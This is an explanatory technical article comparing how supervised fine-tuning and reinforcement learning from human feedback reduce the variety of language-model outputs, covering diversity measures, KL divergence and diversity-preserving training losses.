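# Loss of variety in language models: supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

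## The two kinds of training and how variety is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. They then usually train the resulting base model in two further ways to make it answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, the reward model, which the developers have fitted to human preferences.

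Models with this further training tend to give less varied answers than the base models they started from, and their answers can cluster heavily. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, prompted 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 50 times each for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Researchers disagree about whether the copying or the reward training narrows the answers more, partly because they measure variety in ways that can give conflicting results.

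### Base models and sampling

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. When researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over answers, they call it a policy and write it $\pi$.

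A base model's distribution covers whatever might follow the prompt in a document, not only answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Some of a base model's variety consists of continuations like these, and losing them is not a problem.

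To generate an answer, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales them so that they add up to 1. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same answer. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for instance, keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Temperature and top-p both change the variety of the output without changing the model, so a fair comparison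 between two models has to use the same values for both.

### Copying answers and maximising reward

SFT starts from a set $D$ of prompts with example answers and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the examples. If the model gives a token of the example answer probability 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the model gives it probability 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the example tokens more likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) criticised this loss for not distinguishing serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as using a different synonym. They also objected that it trains the model to make every demonstration more likely,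 including poor ones.

Their remedy was to train on human judgements of the model's own output. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to general instructions, and their recipe at OpenAI became the standard one. First, contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team used SFT to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ on the rankings. Third, the SFT model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. This third kind of training is on-policy, which means the model learns from answers it has just produced.

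The reward model learns from pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). Stiennon and colleagues minimised $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance.

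The last step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from $D$. In the right-hand term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The objective has an exact optimum, discussed below in the account of reward training. In practice, each answer receives a penalty of $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. The penalty is $2.3\beta$ for an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text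 on which the reward model was accurate, and to deter it from "collapsing to a single mode".

Two methods related to RLHF recur in the evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but no separate reward model. It trains directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes a software test. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in 2024, and much of the recent research on reward training uses it. The difference matters for variety because a checker of final answers gives every correct solution the same score, while a reward model's score also depends on tone, length and layout.

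### Mode collapse and the two directions of KL

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator producing samples from only a few peaks when the data has many. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare but partial collapse as common, with a generator making, for example, many pictures of the same dog from different angles. For language models, the term means that answers concentrate on a few types when many types would be acceptable.

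Mode collapse can result from a single round of fine-tuning. The similarly named "model collapse" is a degradation that occurs over successive generations of models, each trained on text from the one before. Rare content disappears first, and most of the variation later.

How readily a training objective leads to mode collapse depends in part on the direction in which it measures KL. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

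$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change the result. For example, a target with two peaks might give probability 0.495 to each of two good kinds of answer and 0.01 to a garbled mixture of them. A narrow, imperfect model might put 0.98 on the first good kind and 0.01 on each of the other two outcomes. A spread-out model, also imperfect, might give each of the three a probability of one third.

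| | Narrow model | Spread-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (target‖model) | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL (model‖target) | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are common in the target. The spread-out model scores better on this measure, even though a third of its output is garbled. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model produces answers that are rare in the target. Here the narrow model scores better, even though it has almost lost a whole peak. A model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both, so the direction matters only when something prevents an exact match.

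Minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising forward KL from the example answers to the model. The RLHF penalty is a reverse KL, from the policy being trained to the reference model, which acts as the target. (*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies training on random rewards, calls the same quantity "forward".) This penalty is small when the policy loses a peak. If the reference model has two equal peaks and the policy keeps one and drops the other entirely, the KL is $\log 2$, about 0.69. At $\beta=0.05$, which several experiments use, the penalty is 0.035 points of reward, so even a slight preference in the reward model can outweigh it.

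### Measures of variety

A measure needs a set of answers to work on, and there are two natural choices. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. Their per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 answers to one prompt, averaged over the prompts:

$$\text{per-input}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

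Here $O_i$ is the set of answers to prompt $i$, $N$ is the number of prompts and $D$ is any measure of variety. Across-input diversity applies $D$ once, to a pool with one answer from each prompt. A model that gives sixteen nearly identical answers to every prompt has low per-input diversity but may still have high across-input diversity, because the prompts differ. Low across-input diversity suggests that the model answers in a similar style whatever the prompt.

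Entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities, without comparing texts. It is defined as $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Training reports often give token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over positions. Token entropy differs from the entropy of whole responses, which accumulates over the text. It also differs from the entropy over final answers, since a model can phrase the same conclusion in many ways. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that none of these quantities by itself shows whether the likely answers are correct.

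The other common measures work on the texts:

- Distinct n-grams: the share of different word sequences of length $n$ among all such sequences in the set. Kirk and colleagues averaged over lengths one to five and corrected for a bias towards short answers.
- Embedding distance: a separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers.
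- Contradiction: a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI) labels pairs of sentences from different answers. More contradictions and fewer entailments (cases where one sentence follows from the other) count as more variety.

The Vendi score turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers. For $n$ answers, it is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $n \times n$ similarity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, after division by $n$. Identical answers give 1, and $n$ answers with no similarity give $n$. When a labeller can sort answers into types, the exponential of the entropy of the type shares also gives an effective number. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 6.23 for their time metaphors, but many of those answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number was 1.86.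 The river metaphor made up 85.1% of these, and the rest were scattered among rare alternatives. Two types of nearly equal size could give the same effective number, so the largest share should be reported with it.

For tasks with a right answer, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, then for independent samples pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, a model that solves every problem in a set with probability 0.3 scores 30% with one try and 97% with ten. A model that solves half the problems with probability 0.8 and never solves the rest scores 40% with one try and 50% with ten. A gain at $k=1$ combined with a loss at large $k$ is therefore a common sign of narrowing. Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers, so ten copies of one proof count as much as ten different proofs.

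### Five answers, several verdicts

Suppose a student asks what to do the night before an exam, and a model gives these five answers: "Go to bed early." "Get plenty of sleep." "Make sure you're well rested." "Don't stay up late." "Turn in at a decent hour." No word occurs twice, but all five answers give the same advice. Another model answers "You should sleep," "You should revise," "You should eat," "You should relax" and "You should pack." The embedding figures below assume a similarity of 0.9 between any two answers in the first set and 0.7 between any two in the second. The other figures are calculated from the answers' text.

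| Measure | Five wordings, one idea | One wording, five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 23 of 23 | 7 of 15 |
| Embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Contradictions | none | none |
| Vendi score from shared words | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1 | 5 |

The first model ranks well ahead by word counts but last by number of ideas. The Vendi score can favor either model, depending on the similarity measure used. Counting contradictions alone does not distinguish the models, because different pieces of advice need not conflict. Counting entailments would, because the first model's five answers more or less imply one another. If "revise" were the only correct answer, the first model's five attempts would be no more useful than one.

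The same problem arises in real experiments. On summaries, Kirk and colleagues found lower per-input diversity after RLHF than after SFT when measured by distinct n-grams and by embedding distance, but no meaningful difference when measured by contradiction between outputs. On general instructions, they found no meaningful differences by any measure. They suspected the measures were at fault, because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence, while these answers were much longer and RLHF had lengthened them further.

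The 0.7 in the example is realistic, and it shows a weakness of embeddings, which can give high similarity scores to answers that express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because answers to the same prompt often had similarities above 0.8. They compared these answers with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median similarity there was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. How much of it is specific to language models is unknown without a matching set of human answers.

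### Shared meaning, different form

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to separate the different kinds of variety. It compares answers on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. The researchers first checked the measures against human judgment. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity and, a day later, for meaning and form separately. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings of form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning, 0.606, though with 90 pairs the size of the gap is uncertain.

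Embeddings can miss differences between answers. Two explanations of what a linear graph is had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but only one correctly described a path. The other required every point to have two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The annotators gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

Qiu and colleagues then took at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended English prompts. They wanted to know whether two different models are about as close to each other as one model is to itself, and defined

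$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$N$ is calculated from three distances: between random pairs of answers, between different models' answers to the same prompt, and between one model's answers to the same prompt. At $N=1$, another model's answer is no further away than a second answer from the same model. At $N=0$, it is as far away as a random text. The models largely shared their content but kept their own wording and habits. $N$ was 0.905 with embeddings and 0.805 with sentence matching, but 0.341 with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, and 0.101 for the habit of ending with a stock closing line.

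The trend over time is also mixed. Among 15 open-weight models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, distances within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% while sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, so a study that used only embeddings would have reported that the models were converging. Model size and design also varied between releases, so the trend cannot be attributed to any one change in training.

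Qiu and colleagues also followed two openly documented training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage. Preference training brought the content of the two families closer together. The average embedding distance between models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after training with verifiable rewards. But differences in headings and in stock openings and closings became pronounced during SFT and grew further by the end. These comparisons are between models, so they do not show whether any single model became more repetitive. They start at SFT because the base models needed worked examples in the prompt and so were not directly comparable. Neither pipeline's preference stage used RLHF with a separate reward model.

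## How copying demonstrations narrows a model

On paper, supervised fine-tuning should leave a model as varied as the people whose answers it copies. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the share of writers who would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Averaged over all of them, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy of the writers' answers, $H(p)$, does not depend on the model, so training can reduce only the KL term. That term reaches zero when the model gives each answer the same probability as the writers do. If the writers divide evenly among ten answers, a perfect copy gives each one a tenth. Forward KL tends to favour a spread-out model over a narrow one, so one might even expect an imperfect copy to spread probability too widely.

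Models still lose variety in experiments. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with one answer each. They measured variety by Self-BLEU, the overlap in word sequences among a model's answers to one prompt, on a scale from 0 (most varied) to 100. For the three models that had only been pretrained, Self-BLEU on short-story continuations rose from 11.4 to 22.5 (Mistral), from 12.3 to 24.5 (OLMo 2) and from 9.3 to 23.8 (Pythia). Variety fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which covered six models on two tasks. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose earlier post-training made it attempt step-by-step reasoning even in a story.

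Some of the lost variety was bad writing. After fine-tuning, the average quality score that a language model judge gave the Mistral stories rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a similar difference in variety for real conversation. On three measures, base models continued Reddit dialogues in more varied ways than their instruction-tuned versions did. Instruction-tuned models have often had preference or reward training too, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of copying demonstrations.

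### One answer shown, ten acceptable

The derivation above assumes that the training data contain every answer in its true proportion, but most fine-tuning sets contain only one answer to each prompt. The target at each position is then a single token with probability 1, so a model minimizes its loss on that example by putting all its probability on that token.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single training step changes a model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities. If four possible tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third, training with cross-entropy loss changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The logit of every token other than the one shown falls in proportion to that token's current probability, whether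 or not it was a good choice. For instance, an example that continues "I like" with "coffee" lowers the logit of "tea" along with those of real mistakes. The changes shrink as the probability of the shown token approaches 1, but they don't stop before it reaches 1.

Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey cat, ten names are acceptable, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.1. The training data contain one of them, "Smoky". The table treats each name as one token and repeats the update with a step size of 1.

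| Updates | "Smoky" | Each other name | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.085 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.027 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 1.8 |

If the data had contained ten copies of the prompt, each with a different name, each name's share of the examples would have equalled its probability. The average update would then have been zero, and the model would have kept producing all ten names.

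Having one example per prompt cannot fully explain the narrowing, because pretraining also shows a model most long contexts only once, and base models remain fairly varied. They can stay varied because a model applies what it learns from one context to related ones. For example, hundreds of requests for pet names, answered by hundreds of people, can teach a model to vary its suggestions even if no request appears twice. Copying narrows a model when it trains on the same few examples long enough to memorise them, or when related prompts do not supply the answers missing from each example. Li and colleagues argue that both are more likely in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the data sets are much smaller and cover less.

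### Few authors, rare patterns and forgetting

More examples restore variety only if they come from people who answer differently. A single OpenAI model wrote all the answers in Alpaca. If such a teacher names nine out of ten grey cats "Smoky", a perfect copy will do the same, and the KL term will be zero. The copy is then less varied than its base model and than people, but as varied as its data. The make-up of the data can therefore matter as much as the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, examines the distinction between the two in three OLMo 3 pipelines.

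Klypa and Cherednichenko name two further causes. They call one ignorance, meaning that the model learns the dominant patterns in the fine-tuning data and neglects the rare ones. Neglecting a rare pattern adds little to the loss. Suppose 1% of the examples have an unusual form and the model gives that form a probability of 0.1%. The error adds only 0.014 to the average loss. If the form made up half the examples and the model gave it a probability of 5%, the error would add 0.83, about sixty times as much. A short training run will mostly correct the errors that add most to the loss.

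Their other cause is forgetting. The base model learned many ways to answer a prompt, from text that is not in the fine-tuning set. Each update slightly lowers the probability of those alternatives, and no example raises it again. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the damage can spread to subjects the examples don't cover and contribute to errors on unfamiliar tasks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with cross-entropy, its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 1.5 points.

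### One best move or several

Nobody has a complete list of acceptable answers in open-ended writing, so it is hard to tell whether narrow data or a faulty loss function reduced a model's variety. A solver can produce such a list for a simple board game. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants, the largest on a 5×5 board where players try to form squares. For each game, they built single-move and multiple-move training sets from the same positions, with the same number of rows. The single-move sets always paired a position with the first best move on the solver's list, while the multiple-move sets paired it with each of its best moves in turn. A position with four best moves therefore appeared four times in both kinds of set, with the same move each time in the single-move set and a different move each time in the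 multiple-move set.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, and sampled eight moves at each of 200 positions per game, half from the training data and half new. Training on a single move raised accuracy but sharply reduced the entropy of the moves. When the model also wrote out its reasoning before moving, entropy on the trained positions fell almost to zero. Training on all the best moves, again with reasoning, gave similar accuracy on the trained positions and kept much more variety. Without reasoning, the model trained on several moves was often less accurate.

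A stronger player must give up bad moves, so some loss of entropy is unavoidable. Sha and colleagues calculated how much. If a position has $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them best, and the model picks a best move with probability $a$, its entropy in bits can be at most

$$H_{\max}=h(a)+a\log_2 k+(1-a)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(a)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $a$. With three best moves among seven, a model that is right 90% of the time can have up to 2.1 bits of entropy, and a perfect player can still have 1.6. The models trained on one move fell far below this ceiling. Most of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had risen much.

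These results are more consistent with narrow data than with a fault in cross-entropy. The demonstrator in the single-move sets always plays the same move in a given position, so a perfect copy has zero entropy. The model was learning this consistency along with the demonstrator's skill, and the consistency was easier to learn.

Raising the temperature did little to restore the lost variety. An increase from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the entropy of whole games by 0.727 for the original model but by only 0.088 after single-move training. A move whose probability is close to zero stays rare after a moderate rise in temperature. The exact amounts may not carry over to other tasks, because the experiment covers one main model family on small games without chance or hidden information, and because explicit reasoning reduced variety in most comparisons even without fine-tuning.

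### Base models and their training data

Plentiful data from many authors may not remove the problem completely. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared three base models with their pretraining text. They gave each model openings of three to five tokens from that text and compared the next two to four tokens it generated with the original continuations.

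Each opening had only one original continuation, so variety could not be measured separately for each opening. Instead, the entropy of the openings alone was subtracted from the entropy of the similarity matrix of opening-continuation pairs. The exponential of the difference is a version of the Vendi score that counts only the variety the openings do not explain.

| Model | Training text | Plain sampling | Top-p at 0.9 | Most likely token |
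|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

The column for plain sampling is the fairest test of the models themselves, because always taking the most likely token removes variety by design. In that column the shortfall was 8% to 12%, and it persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters and in continuations of up to 64 tokens. The share of distinct two-word sequences, which is computed without embeddings, also fell, from 0.709 to 0.558 for OLMo. Wu and Farnia found a similar shortfall in image generators.

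The percentages depend on the measure, and the gap generally widened as the researchers added samples, so 12% is not a fixed property of OLMo. The models were less varied than their data, whereas they should have been more varied if imperfect copying simply spread probability too widely. Fine-tuning may therefore start from a model that is already slightly narrower than human text.

### The case that copying has no built-in direction

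Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that copying demonstrations can leave a model too narrow or too varied. They attribute both errors to an imperfect fit to limited data and argue that both shrink as the fit improves, so in their view copying does not inherently narrow a model.

Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

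$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution, such as the answers of a human population, and $q$ is the model's. Two independent draws from ten equally likely answers collide with probability 0.1. A collision ratio $R$ of 1 means that the model's answers repeat as often as the target's. At $R=2$ the model has half as many effective choices as the target, and below 1 it is more varied than the target.

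Training the same model again on a fresh sample of data would give a slightly different $q$. Averaged over such repetitions, the ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\|b\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\,p\cdot b}_{\text{alignment}}\Big]$$

The bias $b$ is the average model minus the target. The variance term measures how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to another. Variance and squared bias cannot be negative, so they only push towards collapse. The alignment term can have either sign. It is positive when the average model gives too much probability to answers that are common in the target, and negative when the model gives them too little.

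The ten cat names illustrate the variance term. If the target gives each name a probability of 0.1 and a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample, a model trained on one example always gives the name it saw. Averaged over many such samples, the model's distribution matches the target because each name is drawn equally often, so the bias is zero. But each model has a collision probability of 1, so $R$ is 10, and all of the excess is variance. For $n$ examples, the expected collision probability is $0.1+0.9/n$, so the expected ratio falls to 1.9 with ten examples and 1.09 with a hundred.

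The alignment term can outweigh the others. Suppose 70% of people choose one of four options, 10% choose each of the others, and the model still gives each option 25%. The target's collision probability is 0.52, the squared bias is 0.27, and the alignment term is −0.54. $R$ is therefore about 0.48, which means the model is about twice as varied as the people it should imitate.

Skobelev and colleagues then prove a limit on the size of the error:

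$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof treats a collision as an event involving a pair of answers. If the distributions of pairs under $p$ and $q$ are close, the event must have similar probabilities under both. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the difference between these probabilities in terms of KL. The same bound holds if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching. Since SFT minimises the KL on the right, a model with a low enough loss on the whole target population must have about as much variety as that population.

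The guarantee is strongest for short answers. At a KL of 0.01, the collision probability can be wrong by at most 0.1. That limit is informative if the target's collision probability is 0.5, but if the target has ten equally likely names, $R$ could still reach 2. KL also adds up over an answer's tokens. At an average of 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a total KL of 2, and the bound then exceeds 1, the largest error possible. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no useful figure for their own programming experiment.

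Their tests on artificial languages with known probabilities also qualify the claim that limited data don't favour either too much or too little variety. A small data set can make a model too varied, but it mostly pushes the model towards too little variety. They trained 10,000 small models on each of two languages. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample sizes but too narrow at most of the others. Models that started with their probability concentrated on a few common tokens had an average $R$ of about 4.5 after 500 training sequences, largely because of variance.

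### Surveys and computer programs

The evidence from human data is stronger. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex and education, then gave a question and lettered options. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters with the answers of at least 60 real people who shared those traits.

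Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. Qwen3.5-2B was already close to human variety, at 0.99 to 1.10. Training on small amounts of data moved it away from human variety, and its ratio on the GSS rose to 2.22 before falling again. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had medians within 10% of 1. Compared with respondents whose answers were not used in training or in monitoring the loss, the final medians were between 1.03 and 1.08.

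A model with a ratio of 1 could be as varied as people but around the wrong answers, so the researchers also measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The median distance fell from a range of 0.32 to 0.76 to a range of 0.06 to 0.11. The models had learned roughly which answers people give as well as how much people differ.

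For longer output, the researchers used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contests. They converted each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments, layout and variable names. They scored two programs as more similar when it took fewer edits to turn one tree into the other. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. The table compares results on the same problems before and after training on the full data set.

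| Models | Median ratio before | Median ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| The two Gemma models | 1.035 and 1.637 | 0.971 and 0.974 |
| The two Qwen models | 0.740 and 0.844 | 0.915 and 1.003 |

All four medians moved closer to 1, some from above and some from below, although one was already close. The comparison includes only programs that Python can parse, whether or not they solve the problem. Before training, only 43.1% of one Qwen model's programs and 13.5% of the other's could be parsed. The Qwen models' apparent excess of variety was therefore measured on a minority of their output, and differences in default settings between models may have contributed to it.

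### What enough data means in practice

Three thousand examples is a small number for fine-tuning, but the kind of data matters more than the amount. The GSS experiment covered 376 questions, so there were about eight examples per question, divided further among demographic groups. The models cannot have learned each group's distribution from its own members alone, so they must have transferred what they learned between questions and groups. This supports the view that a single answer per prompt is tolerable when many different people answer related prompts.

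Surveys suit this approach unusually well. Pollsters aim to sample a population, tens of thousands of people answer the same questions, and the model has to learn the probabilities of only a few letters. The full GSS training set has 4.7 million answers. Programming contests are another special case, with about 1.8 million accepted Python submissions for 3,113 problems. That is about 577 per problem, though one person can submit several revisions.

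A typical instruction set has neither property. The OpenAI recipe that became standard used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by contractors, and many later sets contain the output of a few models. To train a model to write condolence letters as varied as people's, a developer would need letters by many independent writers on many related occasions, which no editor had selected for one house style. Adding a million letters from one teacher model would bring the student model closer to the teacher's variety, but not to people's.

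This also reconciles the findings of Skobelev and colleagues with those of Klypa and Cherednichenko. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and find less variety in the fine-tuned one. Skobelev and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the source of its training data and find that the gap closes. Both findings can be true of the same model if its training data are narrower than the base model's output. The theorem rules out a permanent bias in the copying itself, but a model that copies a narrow source will still be narrow. The theorem also does not extend to reward training, where the best possible policy can differ from the target however much data there is.

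### Losses that preserve more variety

Where broader data are unavailable, developers can change the loss. Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), the method of Li and colleagues, changes which tokens lose probability. For a shown token $y^*$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{GEM}}=-\log\pi(y^*)+\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y),\qquad q(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1/\beta}$$

and holds $q$ fixed during each update. This $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF. The distribution $q$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own, so most of the reduction falls on tokens that the model currently favours, and unlikely ones are largely spared. In the four-token example, the least likely token receives a push of −0.06 at $\beta=0.7$, compared with −0.10 under cross-entropy. The pressure on the shown token also fades sooner. When it has probability 0.9 and a single alternative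 has 0.1, the push is less than half as strong.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this loss on UltraFeedback, a set of answers by several models. The entropy of its output was 0.76, compared with 0.42 with cross-entropy, and the quality of single answers hardly changed. The extra variety helped when the model was sampled repeatedly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5%, compared with 75.5% with cross-entropy. In chat, when a reward model chose the best of 32 answers, the GEM model's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than the cross-entropy model's. Scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy. The two methods needed nearly the same amount of computation.

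Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM's updates are the same as those of cross-entropy applied to $q$. If training reached its optimum, the model would match the data's distribution raised to the power $\beta$ and rescaled. GEM therefore aims for a distribution flatter than the data's. At $\beta=0.7$, a 90–10 split in the data would become about 82–18. Sampling from an ideal cross-entropy model at a temperature of 1.43 would give the same result, but real fine-tuning stops well before the optimum, so the two methods differ in practice.

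Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), adds a remedy for neglected patterns. It multiplies the GEM update by a weight borrowed from focal loss, which researchers developed for image data with rare categories:

$$g(p)=(1-p)^\gamma-\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the model's current probability for the shown token. At $\gamma=2$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.03 and one with probability 0.1 gets 1.22. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model still gives low probability. The table gives Self-BLEU on short instructions for the three models that had only been pretrained, with the judge's quality score in brackets.

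| Model | Base | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 12.7 (3.8) | 44.5 (4.2) | 29.3 (4.1) | 27.7 (4.1) | 21.2 (4.0) |
| OLMo 2 | 13.9 (3.8) | 45.0 (4.3) | 29.0 (4.2) | 27.0 (4.1) | 21.3 (4.1) |
| Pythia | 8.4 (2.6) | 35.9 (3.8) | 22.2 (3.6) | 17.6 (3.5) | 16.1 (3.5) |

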